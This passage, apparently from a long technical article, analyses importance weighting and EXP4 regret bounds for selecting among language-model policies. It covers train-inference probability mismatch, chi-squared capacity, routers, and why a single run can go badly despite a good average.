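The most extreme published figure comes from *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026). A model attempts a problem, receives a written critique, and tries again with the critique in view. The second attempts are better, so Song and colleagues wanted to use them to train the model to make better first attempts. The behaviour policy μ is the model with the critique in its prompt, and the candidate policy is the same model without the critique.

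On AIME24, a set of 30 problems from a school mathematics competition, the log ratio between the model's probabilities of writing its second attempt with and without the critique averaged 142.16 per answer and 0.1288 per token, with a standard deviation of 0.5506 per token. These averages imply answers of about 1,100 tokens. A log ratio of 142 means that the model would have been about 10^62 times less likely to write a typical second attempt without the critique.

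The average log ratio does not determine the variance. When A and B both write answers, B's answers also have very low ratios for A, but no ratio exceeds 2. The critique-guided policy does not contain the unguided one, so its ratios have no such limit. If the token log ratios were independent and normally distributed, an average of 0.1288 would imply a standard deviation of 0.51, close to the measured 0.55, and the second moment for a whole answer would be around exp(2 · 142), or 10^123. That exponent is not reliable, but no feasible number of samples could compensate for a variance anywhere near that large. Song and colleagues dropped the weights and found that the resulting bias did less harm than the variance.

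### When the recorded probabilities are wrong

A learner that draws from its own mixture can have the same problem if the probabilities it records differ from the ones used to sample the text. This mismatch often comes from the temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens a model's distribution before sampling. At a temperature of 0.5, the software squares each token probability and rescales, so A writes "1" with probability 0.69 instead of 0.6, and B writes it with probability 0.31 instead of 0.4.

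Suppose each answer is one token, with a loss of 1 for "1" and 0 for "0", and the learner selects A with probability 0.9. If it uses the unsharpened probabilities, it calculates that the mixture writes "1" with probability 0.58, when the real figure is 0.654. Its estimate for A then averages 0.654 · 0.6/0.58 = 0.676, and its estimate for B averages 0.451. The expected losses of the policies it samples from are 0.692 for A and 0.308 for B. The estimates therefore shrink the gap between A and B from 0.38 to 0.23, and more rounds will not correct this. The ratios don't reveal the error, because the same incorrect probabilities appear in the numerator and denominator, so the ratios still never exceed 1/w_i.

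The ceiling fails when the numerator and denominator come from different sources, because the candidate as scored is then no longer a component of the mixture. This happens, for example, when the program that wrote the text supplies the denominator and another program scores the candidate for the numerator.

The usual checks can completely miss a mismatch caused by truncated sampling. Many systems cut off the least likely tokens at each step and rescale the probabilities of the rest. Suppose a log comes from A with exactly 5% of the probability cut off at each of 100 tokens, and an operator wants to estimate the loss of A without the cut. Every logged answer has the same ratio, 0.95^100, or about 0.006. The sample variance of the ratios is therefore zero and the effective sample size is the full 10,000, but if all losses are equal, the estimate is about 170 times too small. Without the cut,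 99.4% of A's answers would contain at least one token that the cut would have removed. An operator can easily detect the problem by checking the average ratio, which should be close to 1 but is about 0.006 here.

Even with identical settings, two programs can assign different probabilities to the same text. Inference engines generate the answers, while separate training programs compute gradients. The two kinds of program add numbers in different orders and with different precision, so their rounding errors differ. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) reports that the average gap per token is small for a 1.7-billion-parameter model, but that some tokens differ by nearly one nat. Li and colleagues found a steady gap of about 0.02 nats per token when they stored the sampler's weights in 8-bit numbers to save memory. Over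 long answers the gap came to 8.9 nats, more than the divergence between A and B, although both programs ran the same model.

The gaps are larger in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many sub-networks, because a rounding difference can change which ones are used. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared the odds that two engines gave to each sampled token in one such model. The ratio of the odds averaged 7, but its square averaged 9.2 million. The importance ratio varies less because most tokens are nearly certain, and a large change in their odds barely changes their probability. Even so, the second moment of a single token's importance ratio was at least 22.9, compared with 1.17 in the running example. A handful of tokens must account for most of an average like that, so another sample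 could give quite a different number.

To test whether such gaps matter, the *Diagnosing* study built an engine whose probabilities match the training program's bit for bit. In one comparison on a mixture-of-experts model, the run with a standard engine began to deteriorate after 280 steps, and its score on held-out problems fell from 0.293 to 0.067. The run with the matching engine reached 0.534. Only the engine differed, so this is strong evidence that mismatch alone can ruin training. It is less clear how much the same gaps would hurt a learner that only selects among fixed models, because small errors can't build up in models that are never updated.

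Careful record-keeping solves part of the problem. In *FlashREINFORCE*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) store the probability with which each token was generated, because recomputing it later may give a different value. This requires the engine to return the probabilities it used, as Han and Hu (2026) note in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*. Li and colleagues add that the log should keep the tokens themselves, since converting text back into tokens can split it differently. But even with correct records, two engines can assign different probabilities to the same token. In the *Diagnosing* study's tests on the smaller model, the training reward stayed near 0.93 with the matching engine and fell to about 0.4 with a standard engine, although the trainer used the standard engine's recorded probabilities.

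A learner that draws its own answers can avoid the problem by using the simpler estimate S_i, which needs no text probabilities. This estimate is unbiased for each policy as the learner runs it, whatever the temperature, truncation or engine.

### Policies for which length does no harm

Long answers from another policy can still be useful. In best-of-n sampling, a reference model μ writes n drafts and a scoring program keeps the best one. An answer y can be chosen only if it is among the drafts, and each draft is y with probability μ(y). Best-of-n therefore produces y with probability at most n μ(y), so its importance ratio to μ is at most n, however long the answers are.

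The variance is even smaller when the candidate policy is best-of-n, which returns the highest-scoring of n answers from the reference model. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives upper bounds on its divergence from the reference model of log n − (n − 1)/n for KL and (n − 1)²/(2n − 1) for chi-squared. For n = 16, the KL bound is 1.84 nats and the chi-squared bound is 7.3, so 10,000 graded answers from the reference model are equivalent to at least 1,200 from best-of-16. If ties in score are negligible, the importance ratio for an answer y is approximately n F^(n−1), where F is the share of the reference model's answers that score lower than y. An operator can estimate F from the scores, without token probabilities.

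This works in only one direction. If the log comes from best-of-16 and the operator wants to evaluate the reference model, the ratio is 1/(16 F^15), which becomes enormous for low-scoring answers because the reference model often produces them and best-of-16 almost never does.

Exponentially tilted policies have a similar guarantee. Such a policy multiplies the reference model's probability of each answer by exp(r(y)/β) and rescales, so that

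π(y) = μ(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ_y μ(y) exp(r(y)/β).

The tilted policy maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model μ, and *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) uses it as the benchmark for the best possible trade-off between the two. Since its normalising constant Z cannot be smaller than exp(r_min/β), the ratio of its probability to μ's is at most exp((r_max − r_min)/β). For rewards between 0 and 1, a penalty of β = 0.5 limits the ratio to about 7.4, whatever the length of the answer. With β = 0.1 the limit rises to about 22,000, so the guarantee is only useful when the penalty is fairly large compared with the range of rewards. The same limit applies to the inverse ratio, which is needed when the tilted policy writes the answers and the operator evaluates the reference model.

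Developers often train models towards this optimum, but a trained model only approximates it, so the bound may not hold for it. Training can also change a model's wording habits in ways unrelated to the reward, and each change moves some token ratios away from 1. Best-of-16 differs from its reference model by at most 1.84 nats over a whole answer, or less than 0.002 nats per token for a 1,000-token answer. The two policies that Song and colleagues compared differed by about 70 times as much per token.

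## Average regret and disagreement between policies

When a learner draws every answer from its own mixture, policy i's importance ratio never exceeds 1/w_i. This limit is enough to remove answer length from the bound on average regret. The algorithm is still EXP4, and only one step of its proof needs to change.

### The regret proof

The proof follows a single number, the total weight of all the candidates. Let L̂_i be the total estimated loss of policy i after t rounds, and let

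W_t = Σ_i exp(−η L̂_i).

All the estimates start at zero, so W_0 = N. Each round multiplies policy i's term by exp(−η ρ_i ℓ), and that term makes up a share w_i of the total. Therefore

W_t / W_{t−1} = Σ_i w_i exp(−η ρ_i ℓ).

Two elementary inequalities simplify the right-hand side: e^{−u} ≤ 1 − u + u²/2 for u ≥ 0, and ln(1 + x) ≤ x. *Nearly Minimax-Optimal Regret for Linear Contextual Bandits with Arbitrary Adaptive Action Sets* (2026) uses the same pair to analyse a variant of EXP4. Here they give

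ln(W_t / W_{t−1}) ≤ −η Σ_i w_i ρ_i ℓ + (η²/2) Σ_i w_i ρ_i² ℓ².

The first sum is just the observed loss ℓ, because Σ_i w_i ρ_i = Q(y)/Q(y) = 1. Adding up all T rounds gives an upper limit on W_T. But W_T is also at least as large as any one of its terms, exp(−η L̂_i). Putting the two together, for every policy i,

Σ_t ℓ_t − L̂_i ≤ (ln N)/η + (η/2) Σ_t Σ_j w_j ρ_j² ℓ_t².

This inequality holds in every run, whatever answers the learner happens to draw. Now take i to be the best candidate and average over the draws. The estimate L̂_i averages to that candidate's true expected loss, and no loss exceeds 1, so

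expected regret ≤ (ln N)/η + (η/2) Σ_t V_t, where V_t = Σ_i w_i E[ρ_i²] in round t.

The first term comes from starting with equal weight on every candidate, and it shrinks as the learning rate increases. The second comes from noise in the estimates, and it grows with the learning rate. If V_t is at most v in every round, η = √(2 ln N / (vT)) best balances the two terms and gives a bound of √(2vT ln N).

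### Replacing the number of answers with the number of models

Answer length can affect this bound only through V_t. Auer and colleagues' step bounds V_t by K, the number of possible answers. The ceiling on the ratios gives E[ρ_i²] ≤ 1/w_i, so each term w_i E[ρ_i²] is at most 1 and their sum is at most N. Both bounds are valid, so V_t ≤ min(K, N). For text, N is the smaller, and

expected regret ≤ √(2NT ln N).

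The expected regret of EXP4 over N language models is therefore of order √(NT ln N) at any answer length. For policies A and B, the bound falls from 1.3·10^17 to 167, and the recommended learning rate rises from about 10^−17 to 0.008.

This is the same bound as for the crude method of treating each candidate as an arm. McMahan and Streeter were right that EXP4 had the worse published guarantee, but the gap came from the analysis. In their experiments, EXP4 also performed worse than the crude method when there were many actions, probably because of the original algorithm's uniform exploration.

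### Subtracting the observed loss

The quantity V_t also has an exact form. Since E[ρ_i²] = 1 + χ²(π_i‖Q),

V_t = 1 + D_t, where D_t = Σ_i w_i χ²(π_i‖Q).

D_t is the candidates' average divergence from their mixture. If the candidates are all identical, D_t is zero and V_t is 1. The bound is then √(2T ln N), which is 118 for two candidates over 10,000 rounds, even though a learner choosing between identical policies has no expected regret.

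The superfluous 1 comes from the part of the loss that all the candidates share, which has no influence on the choice between them. Eldowa and colleagues remove it by subtracting the observed loss from every policy's estimate:

ρ_i ℓ − ℓ = (ρ_i − 1) ℓ.

The learner does not have to do this subtraction. Subtracting ℓ from every estimate multiplies all the weights by e^{ηℓ}, and this factor cancels when the learner normalizes them. The selection probabilities are the same either way, so a proof about the shifted estimates also covers the ordinary algorithm.

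The shifted estimates are much smaller when the policies are similar. If the learner shows the single token "1" and the overseer rejects it, shifting changes the estimates from 1.2 for A and 0.8 for B to 0.2 and −0.2, and their mean square falls from 1.04 to 0.04. In general, the second moment of (ρ_i − 1)ℓ is at most E[(ρ_i − 1)²] = χ²(π_i‖Q), so the bound on the average over the candidates falls from 1 + D_t to D_t.

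One repair is necessary, because shifted estimates can be negative and the inequality for e^{−u} fails when u is below zero. But they are never below −1, so the exponent never exceeds η. For x ≤ η,

e^x ≤ 1 + x + c x², where c = (e^η − 1 − η)/η².

The constant c is 0.72 at η = 1 and approaches the old value of 1/2 as η shrinks. The rest of the proof goes through unchanged and gives

expected regret ≤ (ln N)/η + c η Σ_t D_t.

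### Chi-squared capacity

The average divergence D_t depends on the selection probabilities, which change as the learner learns. A bound that holds in advance needs its largest value, the chi-squared capacity:

C = sup over w of Σ_i w_i χ²(π_i ‖ Σ_j w_j π_j).

C is at most min(K, N) − 1. When the learning rate is small, expected regret is at most about √(2CT ln N). The published theorem has a larger constant and bounds regret by the greater of 2√(eCT ln N) and 2 ln N. It uses a learning rate that decreases from round to round, so the learner doesn't need to know T in advance.

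The term "capacity" comes from information theory. In this setting, a sender would encode a message by choosing which policy writes the next answer, and the receiver would see only the text. The capacity measures how much the text reveals about that choice. A high capacity helps the sender but hurts the learner, because a text that identifies the policy that wrote it carries no information about the other candidates.

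Language models agree more on some prompts than on others. In a second theorem, Eldowa and colleagues let the policies change between rounds and replace CT with the sum of the capacities C_t for the individual rounds. A prompt to which every candidate responds in the same way then adds nothing to the main term. The learning rate adapts to the divergences so far and requires only an upper bound on each C_t, such as N − 1.

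An operator can also estimate the average divergence before grading any answers, because it depends only on the texts and their probabilities. For each sampled answer, the operator computes Σ_i w_i (ρ_i − 1)², and the mean over many answers is an unbiased estimate of D_t. If A and B are selected with equal probability, an answer with 50 ones contributes 0, one with 55 contributes 0.93 and one with 60 contributes 0.999. With N equally likely policies, no answer can contribute more than N − 1, so the estimate avoids the rare, enormous values that make estimates from another policy's answers unreliable.

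### Earlier and later measures of agreement

McMahan and Streeter were the first to prove that agreement between experts reduces regret. Their measure is

S = Σ_y max_i π_i(y),

which is 1 for identical policies and never exceeds min(K, N). If every expert recommends a single action, S is simply the number of different recommendations. Their algorithm solves a linear program in each round to decide how to explore, and its regret is at most 2.63√(ST ln N). In their advertising example, S = 20 lowers the bound to 0.097 per round, compared with 0.689 for the crude method. But S refers to the round with the most disagreement, so a single confusing prompt could spoil the basic bound, though they also prove a version that softens this. The bound also never falls below about √(T ln N), however similar the experts are.

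Eldowa, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2023), in *Information-Theoretic Regret Bounds for Bandits with Fixed Expert Advice*, proved the first bound for EXP4 that can shrink to zero. It is √(2TS* ln N), where

S* = Σ_y (max_i π_i(y) − min_i π_i(y)).

The proof subtracts only the part of the loss that corresponds to the lowest probability any candidate gives the answer, so the shifted estimates stay positive and the original inequality still applies. However, a single policy can undo the gain. If it gives an answer almost no probability, the minimum is close to zero and S* counts the answer almost in full, even if all the other candidates agree about it. The capacity avoids this problem by comparing each policy with the mixture.

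These measures differ in a simple example. Suppose there are 100 possible answers and 100 policies, each of which writes its own favourite answer with probability 0.1 and otherwise picks one of the 100 uniformly at random. Then min(K, N) is 100, S is 10.9, S* is 10 and the capacity is 0.99. Substituting each for v in √(2vT ln N), with T = 10,000 rounds, gives about 3,000, 1,000, 960 and 300.

Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues improve the logarithm. Their bound is of order √(Σ_t C_t (1 + ln(N/max(C̄, 1)))), where C̄ is the average capacity over the rounds. When the candidates have almost nothing in common, C̄ is close to N and the logarithm nearly vanishes. The improvement comes from a different rule for turning estimated losses into selection probabilities. In the version for N ≤ K, the rule is

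w_i = 1/(η L̂_i + λ)²,

with λ set so that the probabilities add up to one. These probabilities fall more slowly than EXP4's exponential ones, so the learner goes on testing apparently bad candidates for longer.

The change improves the bound only when there are many candidate policies. For N ≤ K, the proof gives √(8NT), which is smaller than √(2NT ln N) only when there are at least 55 policies. The capacity version has a constant of 38e, or about 103. For A and B, this version gives a bound of more than 16,000, although the total loss over 10,000 rounds cannot exceed 10,000.

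### Policies A and B at different lengths

For A and B, the average divergence is largest when both selection probabilities are 0.5. Swapping zeros and ones turns A into B, so the divergence is the same at w and 1 − w, and Eldowa and colleagues show that for two policies it is a concave function of w. The capacity is therefore

C = ½ Σ_y (π_A(y) − π_B(y))² / (π_A(y) + π_B(y)).

All answers with the same number of ones have the same pair of probabilities, so for 100 tokens the sum over 2^100 answers reduces to 101 terms and can be computed exactly. The last column of the table gives the bound on expected regret over 10,000 rounds from the small-η version of the proof.

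| Tokens per answer | S | S* | Capacity C | Regret bound from C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20 | 0.40 | 0.040 | 24 |
| 10 | 1.47 | 0.93 | 0.303 | 65 |
| 50 | 1.84 | 1.69 | 0.776 | 104 |
| 100 | 1.96 | 1.91 | 0.935 | 114 |
| 200 | 2.00 | 1.99 | 0.993 | 118 |

The bound rises nearly fivefold between 1 and 100 tokens, then levels off. The next 100 tokens add only 3%, and no length can raise it above 118, because two policies cannot have a capacity above 1. With Eldowa and colleagues' published constant, the bound would be 55 for 1 token and about 265 for 100. The second figure is looser than the 167 from min(K, N), so their theorem gives the right order of growth but not the tightest bound for this case.

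The similarity between the policies only partly explains the bound of 24 for single tokens. A's probability of writing "1" differs from B's by 0.2, so their expected losses can differ by as much as 0.2 per round. Always following the worse policy could add 2,000 to the expected loss over the whole run.

### What no algorithm can beat

A lower bound limits how much a better algorithm could reduce the regret. For two policies, Eldowa and colleagues prove that every algorithm has an expected regret of at least √(CT)/(13√2) on some sequence of losses, provided T is not too small. For A and B over 10,000 rounds, this lower bound is about 1 for single tokens and 5 for a hundred tokens. The upper bounds of 24 and 114 are about 22 times as large. The upper and lower bounds both grow in proportion to √(CT), so the capacity is the right measure of difficulty for two policies.

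The proof constructs two situations that the learner can hardly tell apart. In one, answers that A is more likely to write have a slightly lower chance of a bad mark than answers that B is more likely to write; in the other, they have a slightly higher chance. With A and B at 100 tokens, the better policy is ahead by only 0.003 per round. The proof uses a gap of this size because a larger one would be easier to detect and a smaller one would lead to less regret if the learner missed it.

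Regret can grow much more slowly when one candidate is better by a fixed margin Δ on average in every round. With another schedule of learning rates, Eldowa and colleagues bound EXP4's regret in that case by about 266 C ln(T) ln(NT)/Δ. For A and B with a margin of 0.1 and a run of 10,000 rounds, this bound is around 250,000, which is too large to constrain the regret.

With more candidates, the factor ln N cannot always be dropped. Suppose a topic is drawn at random from ten, each with two possible answers, and a policy fixes one answer per topic. This gives 1,024 policies and 20 answers, but the capacity is only 1. Eldowa and colleagues' lower bound for such structures is √(KT)/18, or √(20T)/18 here. The 20 comes from the ten separate two-way choices that the learner has to get right, which are not reflected in the capacity alone.

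*A Tight Lower Bound for Non-stochastic Multi-armed Bandits with Expert Advice* (Chase, Ito and Mehalel, 2025) determines the best achievable expected regret, in the worst case over all possible experts, up to a constant factor. For N ≥ K, it is Θ(√(TK log(N/K))). Satyen Kale proved the upper bound in 2014. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues had proved the matching lower bound only for learners that commit to an expert before seeing any advice.

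In the construction by Chase and colleagues, the actions come in K/2 pairs, each with one right and one wrong action. Every expert belongs to one pair and guesses at random, except for one expert who is right with a slightly higher probability, 1/2 + ε. Finding out whether a pair contains this expert takes about ln(N/K)/ε² rounds, and the learner has to test the pairs one by one. The adversary also leaves the advice in a pair unchanged until the learner tries that pair, so the learner gains no information by only watching the advice. For a shop with ten banners and a million rules, the tight rate has ln(N/K) = 11.5 where EXP4's bound has ln N = 13.8, so the regret differs by only 10%.

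Text belongs to the opposite case, where the number of experts N is at most the number of actions K, and the best achievable rate is Θ(√(TN)). The experts may then all recommend different actions, which makes the problem an ordinary bandit with N arms. EXP4's bound of √(NT ln N) is within a factor of √(ln N) of this rate. These worst-case rates assume that T is at least of order N, since with fewer rounds the learner cannot try every candidate.

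### When sharing information is worthwhile

For long answers from clearly different models, EXP4 becomes a plain bandit algorithm over N models, because almost every text shows which model generated it. The learner still has a regret guarantee, but scoring each text under the other candidates gives it almost no benefit.

The capacity depends on how far two models diverge over a whole answer. If one policy writes "1" with probability 0.51 and another with probability 0.49, their capacity for answers of 1,000 tokens is about 0.30, the same as for A and B at ten tokens, because the KL divergence is about 0.8 nats in both cases. At 8 nats, which A and B reach at 100 tokens, the capacity is 0.935. Two models therefore share much information about a 1,000-token answer only if they differ by less than about 0.001 nats per token. Even an 8-bit copy of a model can count as a different model, since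 the gap of 0.02 nats per token mentioned earlier adds up to 20 nats over 1,000 tokens.

Sharing can still help when an operator has many near-copies, such as neighbouring checkpoints from one training run. Suppose the 1,000 candidates are ten unrelated models with 100 almost identical variants of each. The capacity is then about 9 instead of 999, and the bound for 10,000 rounds falls from about 11,700, which guarantees nothing, to about 1,100. Sharing also helps with short answers, such as a yes-or-no verdict or a category label, because even quite different models often give the same answer.

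A learner benefits from similarity between policies only if it sees the text they produce. Eldowa and colleagues consider a learner that sees only the average loss of the policy it chose, like an operator who sees a model's mean score but none of its answers. For policies that give a favourite answer with probability ε and otherwise pick at random, they prove that regret is at least of order √(NT), up to a logarithmic factor in T, however small ε is. Reducing ε shrinks the differences between the policies' average losses but not the noise in the observations. A learner that sees individual answers can compare the favourite answers directly, and the differences between their losses do not shrink with ε.

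### Routers that treat each model as an arm

Current practice mostly ignores the probabilities of the text. A router is a program that sends each prompt to one of several language models, and researchers commonly treat the models as the arms of a bandit. In *Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback*, Wei, Pal and colleagues (2026) represent each prompt by a vector of d numbers and assume that every model's expected reward is a linear function of that vector. Their router can obtain scores for only m of its T answers. In the notation used here, its regret is of order dT√(N/m), ignoring logarithms, or d√(NT) when every answer is scored. They compare the router with the best model for each prompt, which is a stricter standard than the best single candidate.

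For long answers, the analysis above supports treating models as arms. The pools of models are also small. *Conversational Generalized Linear Bandits with Hybrid Feedback* (2026) uses four models at a time and cites earlier routers with two, four and six. For six models with nothing in common, the capacity is 5 and the bound on EXP4's regret over 10,000 rounds is about 420, or 0.04 per round. Better sharing between models could not reduce regret by much more than that.

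Still, Wei and colleagues' experiments show how much information about the other models can reduce regret. In 60,000 rounds on a dataset of graded answers from six models, a router that obtained 5,000 single scores had a regret of about 2,300. A second router obtained a similar number of scores, 6,000, by getting the scores of all six models on 1,000 prompts, and had a regret of about 670. It could compare all the models on the same prompts and didn't have to send prompts to weak models to learn about them.

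Sridhar, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026), in *Correlation-Aware Contextual Bandits with Surrogate Rewards for LLM Routing*, try to recover some of this information without scoring more answers. They observe that routers largely ignore the correlations between models with similar training data and architectures. Whenever their router scores one model's answer, a separate program predicts the rewards that related models would have received, and the router also learns from these predictions. If the program predicts rewards for m other models in each round, the main term of the regret bound depends on N/(m + 1) instead of the number of models, N, but the bound gains a term that grows with the prediction error. A second version combines this router with an ordinary one, and its regret is of the same order as the better router's.

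Predicted rewards can carry over between models that never write the same sentence, as long as those models tend to succeed on the same prompts. EXP4 needs no predictor and its estimates are unbiased, but it can share a reward only between models that might have written the same text.

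## Why one run can go badly when the average is good

The bound of 167 for policies A and B applies to regret averaged over the learner's random draws, but an operator who runs the selection process once gets only one set of draws. An average regret of 160 could mean that every run has a regret of 160, or that 98% of runs have none and the other 2% have 8,000. EXP4's runs can differ this widely because a single importance-weighted estimate can outweigh thousands of rounds of other evidence.

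### Three kinds of regret

Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi distinguish three quantities:

- The regret of one run is the learner's total loss minus that of the best candidate in that run. It is a random number.
- The expected regret is the average of this number over all possible runs.
- The pseudo-regret is the learner's average total loss minus the lowest average total loss of any single candidate.

Expected regret compares the learner with the best candidate in each run, while pseudo-regret compares it with the same candidate in every run. Pseudo-regret is therefore never larger than expected regret. The two are equal if the prompts and scores do not depend on the learner's earlier choices, because the same candidate is then best in every run.

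Regret and pseudo-regret can differ greatly when losses depend on the learner's earlier choices. Suppose an overseer sees which of two models answers first, and from then on gives that model a loss of 1 and the other a loss of 0 in every round. A learner that chooses between them by tossing a fair coin in each of 10,000 rounds loses about 5,000. Each model's total loss, averaged over all runs, is also about 5,000, because each has an even chance of going first. The pseudo-regret is therefore zero, but the regret is about 5,000 in every run.

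The proof in the previous section averages each candidate's loss before comparing it with the learner's, so it bounds the pseudo-regret. The bound applies to expected regret only when the prompts and scores are fixed in advance.

A high-probability bound limits the regret of a single run, except with probability δ. If it holds for every δ at once, it also limits the expected regret when later prompts depend on earlier answers, which is how Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi derive their bound for that case. In *Nonstochastic Bandits with Infinitely Many Experts*, Meng, Sarkar and Dahleh (2021) point out that EXP4 has no high-probability guarantee, and they prefer such guarantees wherever people need reliable methods. Training that happens only once clearly needs a reliable method, because there are no other runs to offset a bad result.

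### When the selection probability is small

The importance ratio is at most 1/w_i. The bound on average regret multiplies this limit by w_i, so even a tiny w_i does no harm there. In a single run, however, the size of each estimate matters, and 1/w_i can be very large when w_i is small. The selection probability w_i is also random, because it depends on all the earlier estimates. A few unlucky draws lower w_i, which makes the next estimate for the same policy noisier.

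In an example with two policies that never write the same text, T = 10,000 and the recommended η is about 0.0083. After a bad stretch, the better policy's selection probability has fallen to 0.001. The learner then picks it, and the overseer rejects the answer, so the loss is 1. The estimated loss is 1/0.001 = 1,000, and the update multiplies the policy's weight by exp(−8.33), or about 0.00024. This lowers its selection probability to about 2.4·10^−7. If the probability stayed there, the learner would have a 0.24% chance of picking the policy again in 10,000 rounds.

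The better policy's probability can rise only when the rival has losses, and those losses must total 1,000 to offset that one estimate. Even if the rival had a loss of 1 every round, the probability would take about 1,000 rounds to return to 0.001 and another 830 to reach 0.5.

The estimate is still unbiased because it averages out against the zeros that the learner records when it picks the other policy. But the selection probability changes after each such event, so these errors have little opportunity to cancel within one run.

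Policies that share some answers are partly protected from a sudden collapse. If A's selection probability w_A is 0.001 and A produces a 100-token answer with 60 ones, its ratio is 769 instead of 1,000. With one-token answers, its ratio cannot exceed 1.5, however small w_A becomes. A sudden collapse therefore requires policies that are easy to tell apart, as they usually are when answers are long.

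### Why rewards and losses are not interchangeable

The learner could instead estimate rewards as ρ_i r and multiply each weight by exp(+η ρ_i r). This is a different algorithm, even though r = 1 − ℓ, because both versions record a zero for any policy that could not have written the answer, and zero is the best possible loss but the worst possible reward. The table shows what one pick does to a policy with a selection probability of 0.001.

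| Reward for the answer | New selection probability, using losses | New selection probability, using rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.4·10^−7 | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 1.6·10^−5 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.81 |

In the last row, a single good answer multiplies the policy's weight by about 4,000 and makes it the learner's main choice.

In both versions, each round's estimate can be too high by almost 1/w_i but too low by at most 1. With losses, the large errors make a policy look worse than it is, so the learner may abandon a good policy, whereas with rewards they make it look better, so the learner may adopt a bad one.

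A false promotion can be permanent. Suppose a good policy earns 1 in every round, a bad one earns 0.5, and the bad one's selection probability has fallen to 0.0001. The learner has only about a 1.2% chance of ever picking the bad policy again. But if it does, the bad policy's estimated reward is at least 5,000, and the good policy's selection probability drops below 10^−14. The learner then follows the bad policy for the rest of the run, at a regret of 0.5 per round, because each further reward increases the bad policy's lead and the learner never observes the good policy's reward.

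With losses, the same pick is harmless, because an estimated loss of 5,000 makes the bad policy even less likely to be picked again. If the leading policy later starts to do badly, its losses also make its rivals more likely to be picked.

This is why algorithms that use rewards force exploration. Auer and colleagues explain that without it, the learner might give up on an action after low early rewards and miss large ones later. The proof for rewards also requires the exponent to be at most 1, so each policy here must have a selection probability of at least 0.0083.

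Neu (2015) writes in *Explore no more* that many researchers believed high-probability bounds also required forced exploration. Neu instead adds a small constant to the denominator, which would reduce the estimated loss of 1,000 above to 194.

### How large the regret of one run can be

Auer and colleagues give a rough calculation for EXP3 with forced exploration. To limit the reward lost to exploration, the learner can explore in only about 1/√T of its rounds. The smallest selection probabilities are then of order 1/√T, and the variance of a single estimate can be of order √T. Over T rounds, the total variance can reach order T^(3/2), which gives a standard deviation of order T^(3/4). They conclude that the regret "might be as large as" T^(3/4). For 10,000 rounds, T^(3/4) is 1,000, while √T is 100. Beygelzimer and colleagues cite this result for EXP4, as a possible regret of order T^(−1/4)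 per round. The calculation covers only the spread of the estimates, so it makes regret this large plausible but doesn't prove that it occurs.

Without forced exploration, there is a proof of something worse. Pogodin and Lattimore (2019), in *On First-Order Bounds, Variance and Gap-Dependent Bounds for Adversarial Bandits*, study two actions whose losses change halfway through the run. The same argument applies to two policies, C and D, that have no answers in common:

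| | Loss per round, first half | Loss per round, second half |
|---|---|---|
| Policy C | α | 0 |
| Policy D | 0 | 1 |

C is the better policy overall because α is at most 0.5. Pogodin and Lattimore show that for every large enough T, some value of α gives a regret of at least T/4 with a probability that stays above a fixed positive constant as T grows. The variance of the regret is therefore of order T², the highest order possible when losses are bounded. They suspect that few people appreciate how severe the problem is.

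With T = 10,000, η = 0.0083 and α = 0.3, C's true total loss is 1,500. The learner picks C less and less often during the first half. By the 281st time it picks C, C's estimated loss has reached about 1,140, and the probability of picking C again in a given round is about 1 in 13,000. In most runs the learner does not pick C again before halfway. D then starts to lose, and about 1,140 rounds later the learner switches to C.

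In about 9% of runs, however, the learner picks C once more in the first half. That pick adds nearly 4,000 to C's estimated loss and brings it to about 5,100. D's losses in the second half total at most 5,000, so the learner stays with D almost until the end, and its regret is about 3,500.

The average regret is still about 40, well below the bound of 167. In nearly all the other runs, regret is between −700 and −280, because the learner follows D while D is better and then switches to C, and so does better than it would by using either policy throughout. These negative values offset the large losses in the average, but an operator who has only one run, and gets a bad one, still takes the full loss.

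The result covers exponential weights and any other rule that makes a policy's selection probability fall to order 1/T or lower once its estimated loss is behind by order T. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues' rule, under which selection probabilities fall roughly in proportion to 1/L̂_i², just meets this condition when η is of order 1/√T. Pogodin and Lattimore's theorem does not cover the "log barrier" rule, under which selection probabilities fall only in proportion to 1/L̂_i. They speculate that this rule is more stable.

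### A martingale inequality

To bound the regret of one run, compare the learner with candidate i and split the difference into two parts:

Σ_t ℓ_t − L_i = (Σ_t ℓ_t − L̂_i) + (L̂_i − L_i),

where L_i is the candidate's true expected loss over the run and L̂_i is the learner's estimate of it. The inequality from the previous section limits the first part in every run, provided that the squared estimates on its right-hand side stay under control. The second part is the estimation error, which averages zero but can be large in a particular run. In the bad runs above, it is about 5,100 − 1,500 = 3,600, which accounts for all the regret.

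This error is a sum of one term per round. The terms are not independent, because each round's selection probabilities depend on what came before, but each term averages zero given the past. A sum of this kind is a martingale. Beygelzimer and colleagues prove an inequality for martingales in the style of an earlier one by Freedman. Let X_1, …, X_T be the terms, with X_t ≤ R in every round, and let

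S = Σ_t X_t and V = Σ_t E_t[X_t²],

where E_t is the average given the rounds before t. For any λ between 0 and 1/R, chosen in advance, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

S ≤ ln(1/δ)/λ + (e − 2) λ V.

The proof starts from the inequality e^z ≤ 1 + z + (e − 2)z², which holds for z ≤ 1. With z = λX_t, the linear term averages zero, so the average of exp(λX_t) is at most exp((e − 2) λ² E_t[X_t²]). Multiplying over the rounds shows that exp(λS − (e − 2)λ²V) averages at most 1. By Markov's inequality, it exceeds 1/δ with probability at most δ. Taking logarithms and dividing by λ gives the result.

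Both the range R and the variance V must be small. Because λ cannot exceed 1/R, the first term is at least R ln(1/δ). If a policy's selection probability can fall to 0.001, its estimated loss can be too high by almost 1,000 in one round, so R is almost 1,000. For δ = 0.01, the first term is then at least about 4,600, however small the variance is.

The variance matters even when the range is small. If V' is an upper limit on V and is large enough compared with R², the best choice of λ gives

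S ≤ 2√((e − 2) V' ln(1/δ)).

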